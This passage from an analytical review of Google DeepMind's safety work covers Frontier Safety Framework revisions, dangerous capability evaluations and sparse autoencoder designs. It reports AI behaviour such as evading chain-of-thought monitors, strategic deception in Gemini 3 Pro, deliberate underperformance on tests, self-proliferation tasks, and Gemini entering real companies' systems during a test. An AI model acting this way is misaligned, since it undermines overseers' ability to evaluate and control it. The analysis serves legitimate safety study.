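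For deployment, Google dropped the numbered levels and adopted one process for every misuse CCL. Developers build safeguards, test them and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, in a form others can assess. A governance body within the company must accept the case before general release. The framework sets no fixed standard for acceptable risk, so Google decides case by case.

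The map improved, but the rest of the text became less definite. Google dropped the sixfold and three-month rules within nine months of publication. It kept the idea of a buffer and wrote that it might test more often if progress sped up, but outsiders could no longer work out when a test was due. In version 2.0, Google also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

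Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) no longer has that last condition, but Google may still consider rivals' behavior when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It can reason that its own release adds little danger if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

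The same revision removed the clause about stopping. That March, METR (2025) had listed conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of these policies. Google kept an equivalent condition for release. It must approve the safety case for any model at a misuse CCL before releasing it, which is a clearer rule than anything in version 1.0. However, the framework no longer explicitly mentions the possibility of pausing development. Version 3.0 requires adequate security for a model at a CCL before Google develops it further, but Google can meet that condition by matching the security of comparable models elsewhere.

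Several definitions also lost their numbers. In version 1.0, the threshold for accelerating AI research was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0 it was a doubling of 2020–2024 rates, and in version 3.0 it is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The definition also used to include models that could be used to accelerate progress this much. It now includes only models that have been, so a model reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described the new definitions as sharpened to single out the most critical threats. The threshold for automating research did become more concrete. It is now the ability to do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

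Version 3.0 also added a CCL for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to contribute to severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and considers modest security enough, because it thinks such harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

### Misalignment in the framework

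Version 2.0 of the framework added a section on misalignment, which the team had left for future work in 2024. Google removed the autonomy domain, saying the new section covered most of that domain's advanced risk. The section set two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out steps that serve a goal. At level 1, a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control. Google's remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. At level 2, a model could undermine control even with such a monitor. Google had no remedy for that level and listed the problem as a subject of research.

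Google openly acknowledged the gap but did not say it would stop at level 2. In version 3.0, it weakened the section by labeling it "illustrative only" and attaching no criteria for acceptable risk. Flynn and colleagues nevertheless presented the revision as expanding the framework's treatment of misalignment. They had some grounds for this, because Google now required safety cases for large internal deployments of models that reach the machine learning CCLs. This requirement partly addressed Stein-Perlman's 2024 concern about models used inside the company.

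Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps level 1 almost word for word but renames it "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and makes it a tracked capability level (TCL), which marks a risk of harm that is significant but not severe. The threshold therefore ranks lower than in 2025 but has more practical effect. Once a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable.

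The old level 2 has no direct successor. Google now relies on the machine learning CCLs to indicate when misalignment could become severe. Those CCLs measure a model's ability to accelerate research, and a model might learn to get around a monitor before it could speed up research by much.

The same version introduced a tracked level for CBRN weapons and raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "2+". This adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. In version 3.0, Google would find a risk acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions held. It closed this small loophole in version 3.1 by removing the words "for example".

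Google has since restricted a release without a clause requiring it to. On 30 September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels and covers independent external testing. The decision supports the team's view that actions matter more than wording, but it concerned only release, and the clause that Google dropped also covered development.

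### Shah's case for auditors

In the 2024 post, the team defended the lack of commitments as suitable for an early stage. Shah went further in the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded in December 2025, arguing that companies should generally not make firm safety commitments.

He argues in part that good practice keeps changing. A few years earlier, many researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to models' training data so the models could help with alignment research. Most now think developers should filter such writing out. A company that had committed to the first policy would now be doing the wrong thing.

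Shah also thinks that commitments aren't binding, because a company that announces one in a blog post can withdraw it in another. He gives the example of Anthropic, which used strong language in the first version of its policy and later softened much of it. Shah thought Anthropic was right to soften the language and had been wrong to use it in the first place. When the interview came out, Wiblin noted that Anthropic had published a third version after the recording, which mostly dropped the term "commitment". Shah trusts what Google says more than what Anthropic or OpenAI says because Google is "very paranoid about commitments". He believes version 1.0 of Google's framework, despite the complaints about it, gave the public a more accurate idea of what the company would do.

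Google's revisions count against this last claim. The testing schedule, the most specific statement in version 1.0, lasted less than nine months, and the hold clause lasted sixteen. Google had warned readers to expect substantial changes, so it didn't mislead them, but they couldn't have used the document to predict its later policy. The revisions fit Shah's broader point that company documents don't bind the companies that write them, and they give outsiders little reason to treat Google as an exception.

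Wiblin objected that people outside a company may not trust its staff to do the right thing when the time comes. In response, Shah pointed to the third-party evaluators he recommends, who would publish their findings with sensitive parts removed. He prefers evaluators to rules because a rule written in advance can't adapt. He argues that clever people who want to get around a rule will succeed unless it is so strict that it becomes hugely expensive. When Wiblin suggested central banks as a model, with expert supervisors in constant contact with the banks they oversee, Shah said that was almost exactly what he wanted. He recommended scorecards as a second-best option and named Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch as his favorite.

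The weak point is how auditors would gain access. Wiblin proposed that companies commit to giving access to any evaluator who meets reasonable standards. Shah had more sympathy for this than for most commitments but still resisted it, partly because evaluators might not be able to keep information about weapons as secure as Google does. That concern is fair, but a company could address it by setting security requirements for evaluators. Without some obligation, companies choose what auditors see, and they are least likely to grant access when they have something to hide.

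The safety team cannot fill that role either. Shah described its part in training and release decisions as advisory. If the team objects to a launch, he takes the matter to Dragan, who may recommend against launching, but Google's chief executive makes the final decision. In 2026, Google also moved some of its risk assessors, the responsibility team, further from the researchers and closer to its policy staff. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to a Russian technology reporter writing as Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*.

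A company can also take a middle course between fixed promises and none. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed or changed, with their original wording and target dates. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways past its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. It recorded the goal as completed in October 2026. Anthropic can still change its goals and judges its own success, but anyone can see what it originally said. This approach would address Shah's worry about getting stuck with outdated promises, and Google could have used it for its testing schedule.

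### What the law now requires

In 2024, publishing a safety framework was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish one, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

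SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This weakens Shah's argument that a company can always get out of its written commitments. The company can still revise the text, but breaking a promise that is still in force is illegal. The requirement gives a cautious company another reason to promise little, because wording such as "may" and "where appropriate" now reduces its legal risk as well as giving it flexibility. Neither law settles the 2024 dispute, because a company can publish a framework and follow it fully without saying what would make it stop.

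Illinois has come closer to what Shah recommends. In July 2026, the state adopted the country's first law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How closely this resembles bank supervision will depend on what the auditors can see.

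## Dangerous capability evaluations and what they can rule out

A threshold such as "enables an amateur to carry out severe cyberattacks" is useful only if someone can tell when a model is approaching it, which is what dangerous capability evaluations test. Google ran these evaluations on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2. Shah and colleagues cite the Gemini 1.5 results to argue that doing the work matters more than promising to do it.

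### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause severe harm if someone tried to make it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. In a capability test for hacking, researchers tell the model to break into a practice server and see whether it succeeds. In an alignment evaluation, they might give it a harmless task, leave it an easy way to break into something, and see whether it does.

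Inclinations are harder to test. A model's answers may indicate no objection to shutdown, yet it may still resist when it gets a real chance to. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers assume the worst about inclinations and treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing it were misused or misaligned. By "extreme" they mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can fall well below that threshold and still help someone commit fraud.

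Dangerous capability evaluations can use the same tasks as ordinary benchmarks, and some of Google's tasks come from public ones. They differ mostly in how testers use the tasks. Benchmarks compare models under standard conditions, while people testing for danger try to find the highest score anyone could get out of the model, and hope that even this score is low. The tasks also have to represent a particular threat.

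One such threat is self-proliferation, the self-copying described in the framework's autonomy level. Letting a model try this on the open internet would be reckless, so testers give it some of the tasks this requires, such as installing a Bitcoin wallet or setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. They also divide each task into milestones and test those separately. A model that can't do the tasks presumably can't self-proliferate, and the milestones give some idea of how far off it is.

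Elicitation means trying to get the best possible performance out of a model. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further or let it try many times. In the hacking tests described in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model could run commands, write Python scripts and search the web, and the software around it prompted it to revise its plans. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it.

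The number of attempts matters a lot. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a challenge in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and about an 87% chance in 200. The number of attempts also determines how much repeated failure can rule out. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26%. After 200 straight failures the limit is about 1.5%, which may still be too high if an attacker can try thousands of times unnoticed.

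### The 2024 results

The framework announcement by Dragan and colleagues describes a suite of tests that emphasizes autonomous agents, and methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. In *Gemma 2*, Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues (2024) report the 27-billion-parameter model's results on these tests alongside those of two Gemini models.

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
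|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, a public set of hacking puzzles | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 34 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking puzzles | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Harder hacking tasks based on Hack The Box, a training site | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation: jobs completed from start to finish | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation: milestones reached | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
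| Self-proliferation: expert help needed for all the jobs | 13,026 bits | 11,046 bits | 12,462 bits |
| Persuasion: participants who clicked a suspicious link | 18% | 36% | 34% |
| Persuasion: participants who ran unreadable code | 14% | 17% | 11% |

In the hacking puzzles, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than twice as many of the public puzzles as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but only one more of Google's own and none of the hardest set. For security reasons, Google left out the public puzzles that need internet access, so these scores aren't comparable with other companies' scores.

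In the self-proliferation tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro could do many of the steps but couldn't put them together. It managed every milestone of two tasks separately but completed neither task from start to finish. It also failed the easiest task, installing the Bitcoin wallet. The last measure is how much information an expert would have to supply for the model to finish every task, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That amount fell by 15% from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a modest change that doesn't show up in the end-to-end scores, which were all zero.

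Google also gave the models multiple-choice questions about finding weaknesses in code, and on most of these datasets the models did little better than guessing. Riviere and colleagues report that Gemma 2 had low knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards, but they give no scores for this.

The models did best at persuasion. In one study, 100 people role-played a conversation with an old friend, and 82% of them felt a personal connection with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another, the model posed as a tutor while secretly trying to get participants to do something unwise, and it often succeeded. Riviere and colleagues think this was probably because people trust the setting of a paid online study. Other results support this explanation. When the models tried to talk participants into giving part of a £20 bonus to charity, they did no better than a simple request. They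 were also worse than people at arguing for a false answer to a factual question. People moved participants' beliefs toward the false answer by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a margin of error of 5.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

Gemma 2 was weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro on most of these tests, but it needed testing at least as much because Google was going to publish its weights. Gemini runs on Google's computers, so Google can filter requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download Gemma 2 and keep it, which is why Riviere and colleagues call the release irreversible.

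Anyone with a copy of an open model can train away its refusals, teach it hacking, connect it to new tools or combine it with models released years later. Tests of an open model should therefore try to anticipate these changes. Google tested the version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, and the account of the tests mentions no extra training to make it better at hacking.

Riviere and colleagues expected the release of Gemma 2 to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. This was reasonable, since four open models, including two of Meta's, ranked above Gemma 2 27B in their own comparison, which was based on blind votes by users. Popularity with users is a rough guide to hacking ability, but a criminal who wanted a capable open model had other options. The same reasoning would not apply to the most capable open model.

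Shah and colleagues say they are especially happy to have "helped develop open sourcing norms" through these tests. Testing a model before an irreversible release is a good norm, though they give no example of another developer adopting it.

### The case for ruling out extreme risk

The post has only one sentence on what the Gemini 1.5 tests proved, that they were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence, and it doesn't give the argument. The argument presumably goes like this:

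1. Gemini 1.5 could cause extreme harm only by having one of the dangerous abilities on the testers' list.
2. The tasks track those abilities, so a model that fails the tasks lacks the abilities.
3. The testers got close to the best performance the model was capable of.
4. Later improvements, such as better prompts and tools, will not take the model past the safety buffer.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, but each of them is open to objection.

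Testers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a user or another AI system can supply an ability that the model lacks. For instance, a person could have connected the self-proliferation steps that Gemini 1.5 managed only separately. But the more a person has to supply, the less the model contributes, and Gemini 1.5 needed a lot of help. Unforeseen dangers are also most worrying in very capable models, which might invent new strategies. Gemini 1.5 couldn't install a Bitcoin wallet, so it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe in a way nobody foresaw.

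The argument is harder to make for persuasion, because the models partly succeeded at it. The first version of the framework had no capability threshold for persuasion, so it didn't define what result would count as a warning. The scores alone therefore couldn't rule out extreme harm from persuasion, and doing so took judgment. That judgment was probably right, since getting volunteers to click a link is a long way from destabilizing a country.

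A model may fail a task for reasons that have little to do with the danger, such as a clumsy interface. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. All the models in the table got zero on the hardest hacking tasks, although Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly the best of them at hacking. The main reply is that most of the tasks were much easier than the crimes they represented, so failing them is strong evidence that a model couldn't commit those crimes. Multiple-choice questions about weapons work in the same way. Google describes the knowledge they cover as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score means little by itself. These tests can therefore support an argument that a weak model is safe, but they don't help once models start to score well.

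Researchers had been using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for many months before they showed that it performed much better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning first. Shevlane and colleagues use this example to show that a model can have unknown abilities. Google's testers might have missed something similar in Gemini 1.5, even though they had better access to the model than anyone outside the company, because OpenAI's staff had the same advantage with GPT-3. The best reply to this concern is the safety buffer, which is partly meant to allow for such discoveries.

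A model could also fail on purpose if it understood that researchers were testing it and that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is very unlikely to have happened with Gemini 1.5, because even the later Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved only 3 of 11 challenges that require a model to understand its own situation and 1 of 4 that require it to act without arousing suspicion. A model that was good at hiding its abilities could have failed these challenges on purpose too, but Gemini 1.5 would then have needed a skill at concealment that later Gemini models never showed.

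Scores can rise quickly between model generations. An earlier generation of Gemini solved 28 public hacking puzzles, and a later one solved 62. That increase came from a new model. Giving an existing model new tools would usually raise its score less, but nobody in 2024 could say how much less. Google could test Gemini 1.5 again and withdraw it if necessary. It couldn't withdraw the copies of Gemma 2 that people had downloaded, so that model's safety buffer had to last as long as people kept them.

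Later results give some support to the 2024 conclusion. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model tested with better methods, was still below every critical capability level (CCL). If so, Gemini 1.5 must have been too. Google made both judgments and rewrote the levels in between, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the 2024 conclusion was very probably true. Rough tests were good enough mainly because Gemini 1.5 was so far from being dangerous. The same tests could not have supported the same conclusion about a model close to a CCL.

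### Results as models came closer

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, a score meant to flag that a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. Google then looked more closely and concluded that the model was still below that CCL.

Google also introduced new hacking tests with the Gemini 2.5 models. It first used them alongside its older puzzles, but by the Gemini 3 Pro report it had retired the older ones because they added little information. To design the new tests, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of it AI might automate. If one phase makes up 40% of the cost and a model can do half of it, the attack becomes 20% cheaper. Google identified four key skills: reconnaissance, developing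 tools, using tools, and staying hidden. It then had 50 challenges built to test them, 12 of them hard.

The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted them anyway. Google still placed the model below the CCL because it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish.

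An early warning test is supposed to be easier than the real thing, and Google says it commissioned the harder set because it expected the old one to become inadequate. The new test's arrival just as the model passed the old one therefore needn't be suspicious. The score of zero has the same limitation as in 2024, because it doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro failed at the first stage of each attack or at the last.

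The results on weapons are harder to interpret because Google changed the standard. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google could not initially rule out that it had also reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. Version 3.0 of the framework then redefined the CCL in terms of the additional real-world harm a model would be expected to cause. Gemini 3 Pro later did better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a test of virology lab skills, yet Google placed it below the alert threshold.

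There are good reasons for the new definition. Google calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where an attacker needs practical laboratory skill. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but added little to what is on the web. Outside testers found that it saved trained people time but was of little use to others and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomized trial in which novices did laboratory work with AI models or with the internet alone. But expected harm is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and a company that loosens a standard soon after a model reaches it will attract suspicion even if the new standard is better. Google kept its weapons safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, which limits the practical effect of the change.

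Google also adopted a rule for doubtful cases. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels and protects the model as though it had. In 2024 the team only had to show that a weak model was safe, but under this rule, uncertainty about a strong model is enough to trigger protections.

The other results for Gemini 3 Pro were further from the thresholds:

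- **Manipulation.** In a study with 610 participants, it changed beliefs and behavior more than a set of written arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, without evidence that this made it more effective.
- **AI research.** It had 16 two-hour attempts at each of five research engineering tasks, and its overall score was well below the alert threshold.
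- **Misalignment.** Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was bad at understanding its situation and at avoiding detection.

In the last result, Google had evidence that Gemini 3 Pro had a bad inclination. Google still concluded that the model was safe, because capability tests suggested that it lacked the ability to act on that inclination. This argument was reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it weakens with each new model that is better at concealment.

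The tests become less reliable as models learn to recognize them. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini behaved worse in some alignment evaluations when it recognized them as tests, because it treated them as tests of strategic ability. A model might also deliberately underperform. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the weapons tests, a problem that hardly arose with Gemini 1.5. Google also finds that the model automates some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but does not significantly accelerate the research as a whole.

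Testing can also do harm, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test that May, but did not consider this misalignment.

### Google's record on transparency

Shah and colleagues had some basis for taking pride in their transparency in August 2024, because they had published tasks, scores and failures for three generations of models. But even the Gemini 1.5 results had been slow to appear. According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google announced the model in February 2024 but didn't publish the results until June. Ten months later, those results were still Google's latest report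 on dangerous capabilities.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview in late March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that the missing report appeared to break. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including dangerous capability results where it was responsible to share them. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that year and at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

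Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. In it, the company said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, once the models were generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He said the lack of key results suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing its most powerful model or had decided to withhold results until the model left preview. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that Google had released too little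 information, too late, for anyone to verify whether it was keeping its promises.

The longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested its models, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

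Much of this dispute is about what counts as a release. If a preview doesn't count, Google published its report more or less on time. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and for safety purposes they were right, because someone planning a cyberattack can use a preview as easily as a finished product. Gemini 2.5 Pro also set off Google's first cyber alert, so outsiders had more reason to want early results for it than for any other release.

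Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro. The Stack's launch-day article, *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform*, already linked to the full framework report. Google's reporting had also improved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared AI companies' disclosures, recorded that Google had described the set-up, elicitation and baselines for its hacking tests. The Gemini 3 Pro report goes into more detail, but it doesn't say who ran most of the external tests, information the lawmakers had also asked for.

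The improvement didn't carry over to the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google published only a short summary of the framework tests. The summary reported no new alerts and some gains in AI research and misalignment-related abilities, but the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized it for giving no details. This matches the practice described on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page of putting full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. A summary may be enough for a small update, but readers have to trust Google that the update is small.

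The report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model that Google held back from the general public, is much longer, at more than 90 pages. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. The Argon tests can rule out dangerous capabilities only in Argon, so a stronger model needs its own assessment.

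## Sparse autoencoders and the two designs the team introduced

Mechanistic interpretability, the third of the team's bets, is the study of a model's internal computations. In 2024 most of this work used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few parts that people can hopefully understand. The team introduced two designs, Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which Shah and colleagues say "substantially improved the Pareto frontier of reconstruction loss vs sparsity". That means they represent activations more accurately with the same number of parts, or equally accurately with fewer.

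### Why single neurons are hard to read

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. Researchers can sometimes interpret these numbers by checking which texts raise a single neuron's value, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both legal terms and Korean text, a high value doesn't show which is present.

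*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It treats a feature, such as "this text is about basketball", as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some interference between them. This arrangement, called superposition, would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

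They demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighboring directions are 72° apart. A feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its two neighbors and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on each of the other two features. A ReLU, a standard component that sets negative numbers to zero, removes the negative readings. The two false readings of 0.31 remain, but they do little harm if the features rarely occur together.

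Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. They also found it hard to define a feature, and loosely defined it as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. As a result, nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with the ones an SAE finds.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to undo superposition. It takes the activations x from one place in a model, a list of n numbers, and approximates them as

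x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each dᵢ is a feature direction of length 1. Together these directions form the SAE's dictionary, which is the same for every text. The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i in this text. It is never negative and is usually zero. The dictionary has many more directions than there are dimensions, with M = 131,072 in many of the team's SAEs.

An encoder computes the strengths, and a decoder turns them back into activations:

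f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the feature directions. The number that goes into the ReLU for each feature is its pre-activation. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. It learns them from many millions of activations by minimizing a loss, which in the version that Anthropic researchers had made standard is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

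The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of all the feature strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

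Researchers want to keep the number of active features (known as L0) low. They used L1 instead because training follows the slope of the loss, and L0 changes in jumps, so it has no slope to follow.

To compare two designs, researchers train several SAEs of each with different values of λ and plot reconstruction error against L0. The curve through each design's best results is its Pareto frontier, and the better design has the lower curve.

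### Shrinkage

Suppose the activations consist of a single feature with strength 1, and the SAE already has the right direction for it. If the SAE outputs a strength of f, its loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE therefore outputs ½. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

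If a feature's true strength is z, the best estimate is z − λ/2, or zero if z is smaller than λ/2. So the penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also lowers the estimate of every remaining feature by λ/2, an effect called shrinkage.

Multiplying the results by a constant afterwards doesn't fully fix the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. The team checked this by taking a trained standard SAE, keeping its directions and retraining only its estimates of strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement from Gated SAEs.

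### Gated SAEs

The encoder of a standard SAE decides which features are active and estimates how strong they are. The penalty is necessary for the first task but harms the second. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues discussed the paper on the Alignment Forum, Shah explained that the penalty only needs to apply to one bit per feature, which records whether the feature is on or off.

A Gated SAE therefore has two encoders:

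π(x) = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

m(x) = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

If a feature's gate value π is above zero, the feature is active and its strength is m. Otherwise, its strength is zero.

The on/off step has no useful slope, so ordinary training can't adjust the gate through it. The team got around this with a loss of three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term trains the strengths and the dictionary without penalizing them. The second pushes gate values down. With only these two terms, the gate would learn to turn every feature off, as Shah explained to a reader who asked about the third. The third term penalizes poor reconstruction from the gate values alone, which keeps the gate open for features that matter. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate values, which the second term shrinks, can't distort the dictionary.

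Two full encoders would need many more parameters. The team made them share directions, so that for each feature the row of W_mag is the row of W_gate multiplied by a positive number e^r. The gate is then open exactly when the value going into m is above

θ = b_mag − e^r b_gate.

A Gated SAE with shared directions is therefore equivalent to an ordinary SAE with a separate threshold for each feature. It is more complicated to train, though, and each training step takes up to 50% more computation.

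### JumpReLU SAEs

Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built the threshold in from the start. They replaced the ReLU with a function that other researchers had named JumpReLU:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three features have pre-activations of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.05, but only the second feature is present, so the other two values are interference. The table compares an ordinary ReLU, a ReLU with its bias lowered by 0.5 to remove the interference, and a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5.

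| Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU with bias lowered by 0.5 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Active features | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary ReLU gets the second feature right but keeps the two false ones. Lowering the bias removes the false ones but shrinks the real feature to 0.7. The JumpReLU removes them and leaves the real feature at 1.2.

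The team also replaced the L1 penalty with the count itself:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Each active feature now adds a penalty of λ, however strong it is, so underestimating its strength has no benefit. In the earlier one-feature case, leaving out a feature of strength z adds z² to the error and removes the penalty of λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, or 0.5 when λ = 0.25, and the SAE can output any stronger feature at full strength.

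The difficulty is how to learn the threshold. In the example, raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing, because none of the three pre-activations lies between those values. For almost any single input the loss is flat in θ and gives training nothing to follow. Over many inputs, however, a few pre-activations will fall in that gap, so the average loss does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

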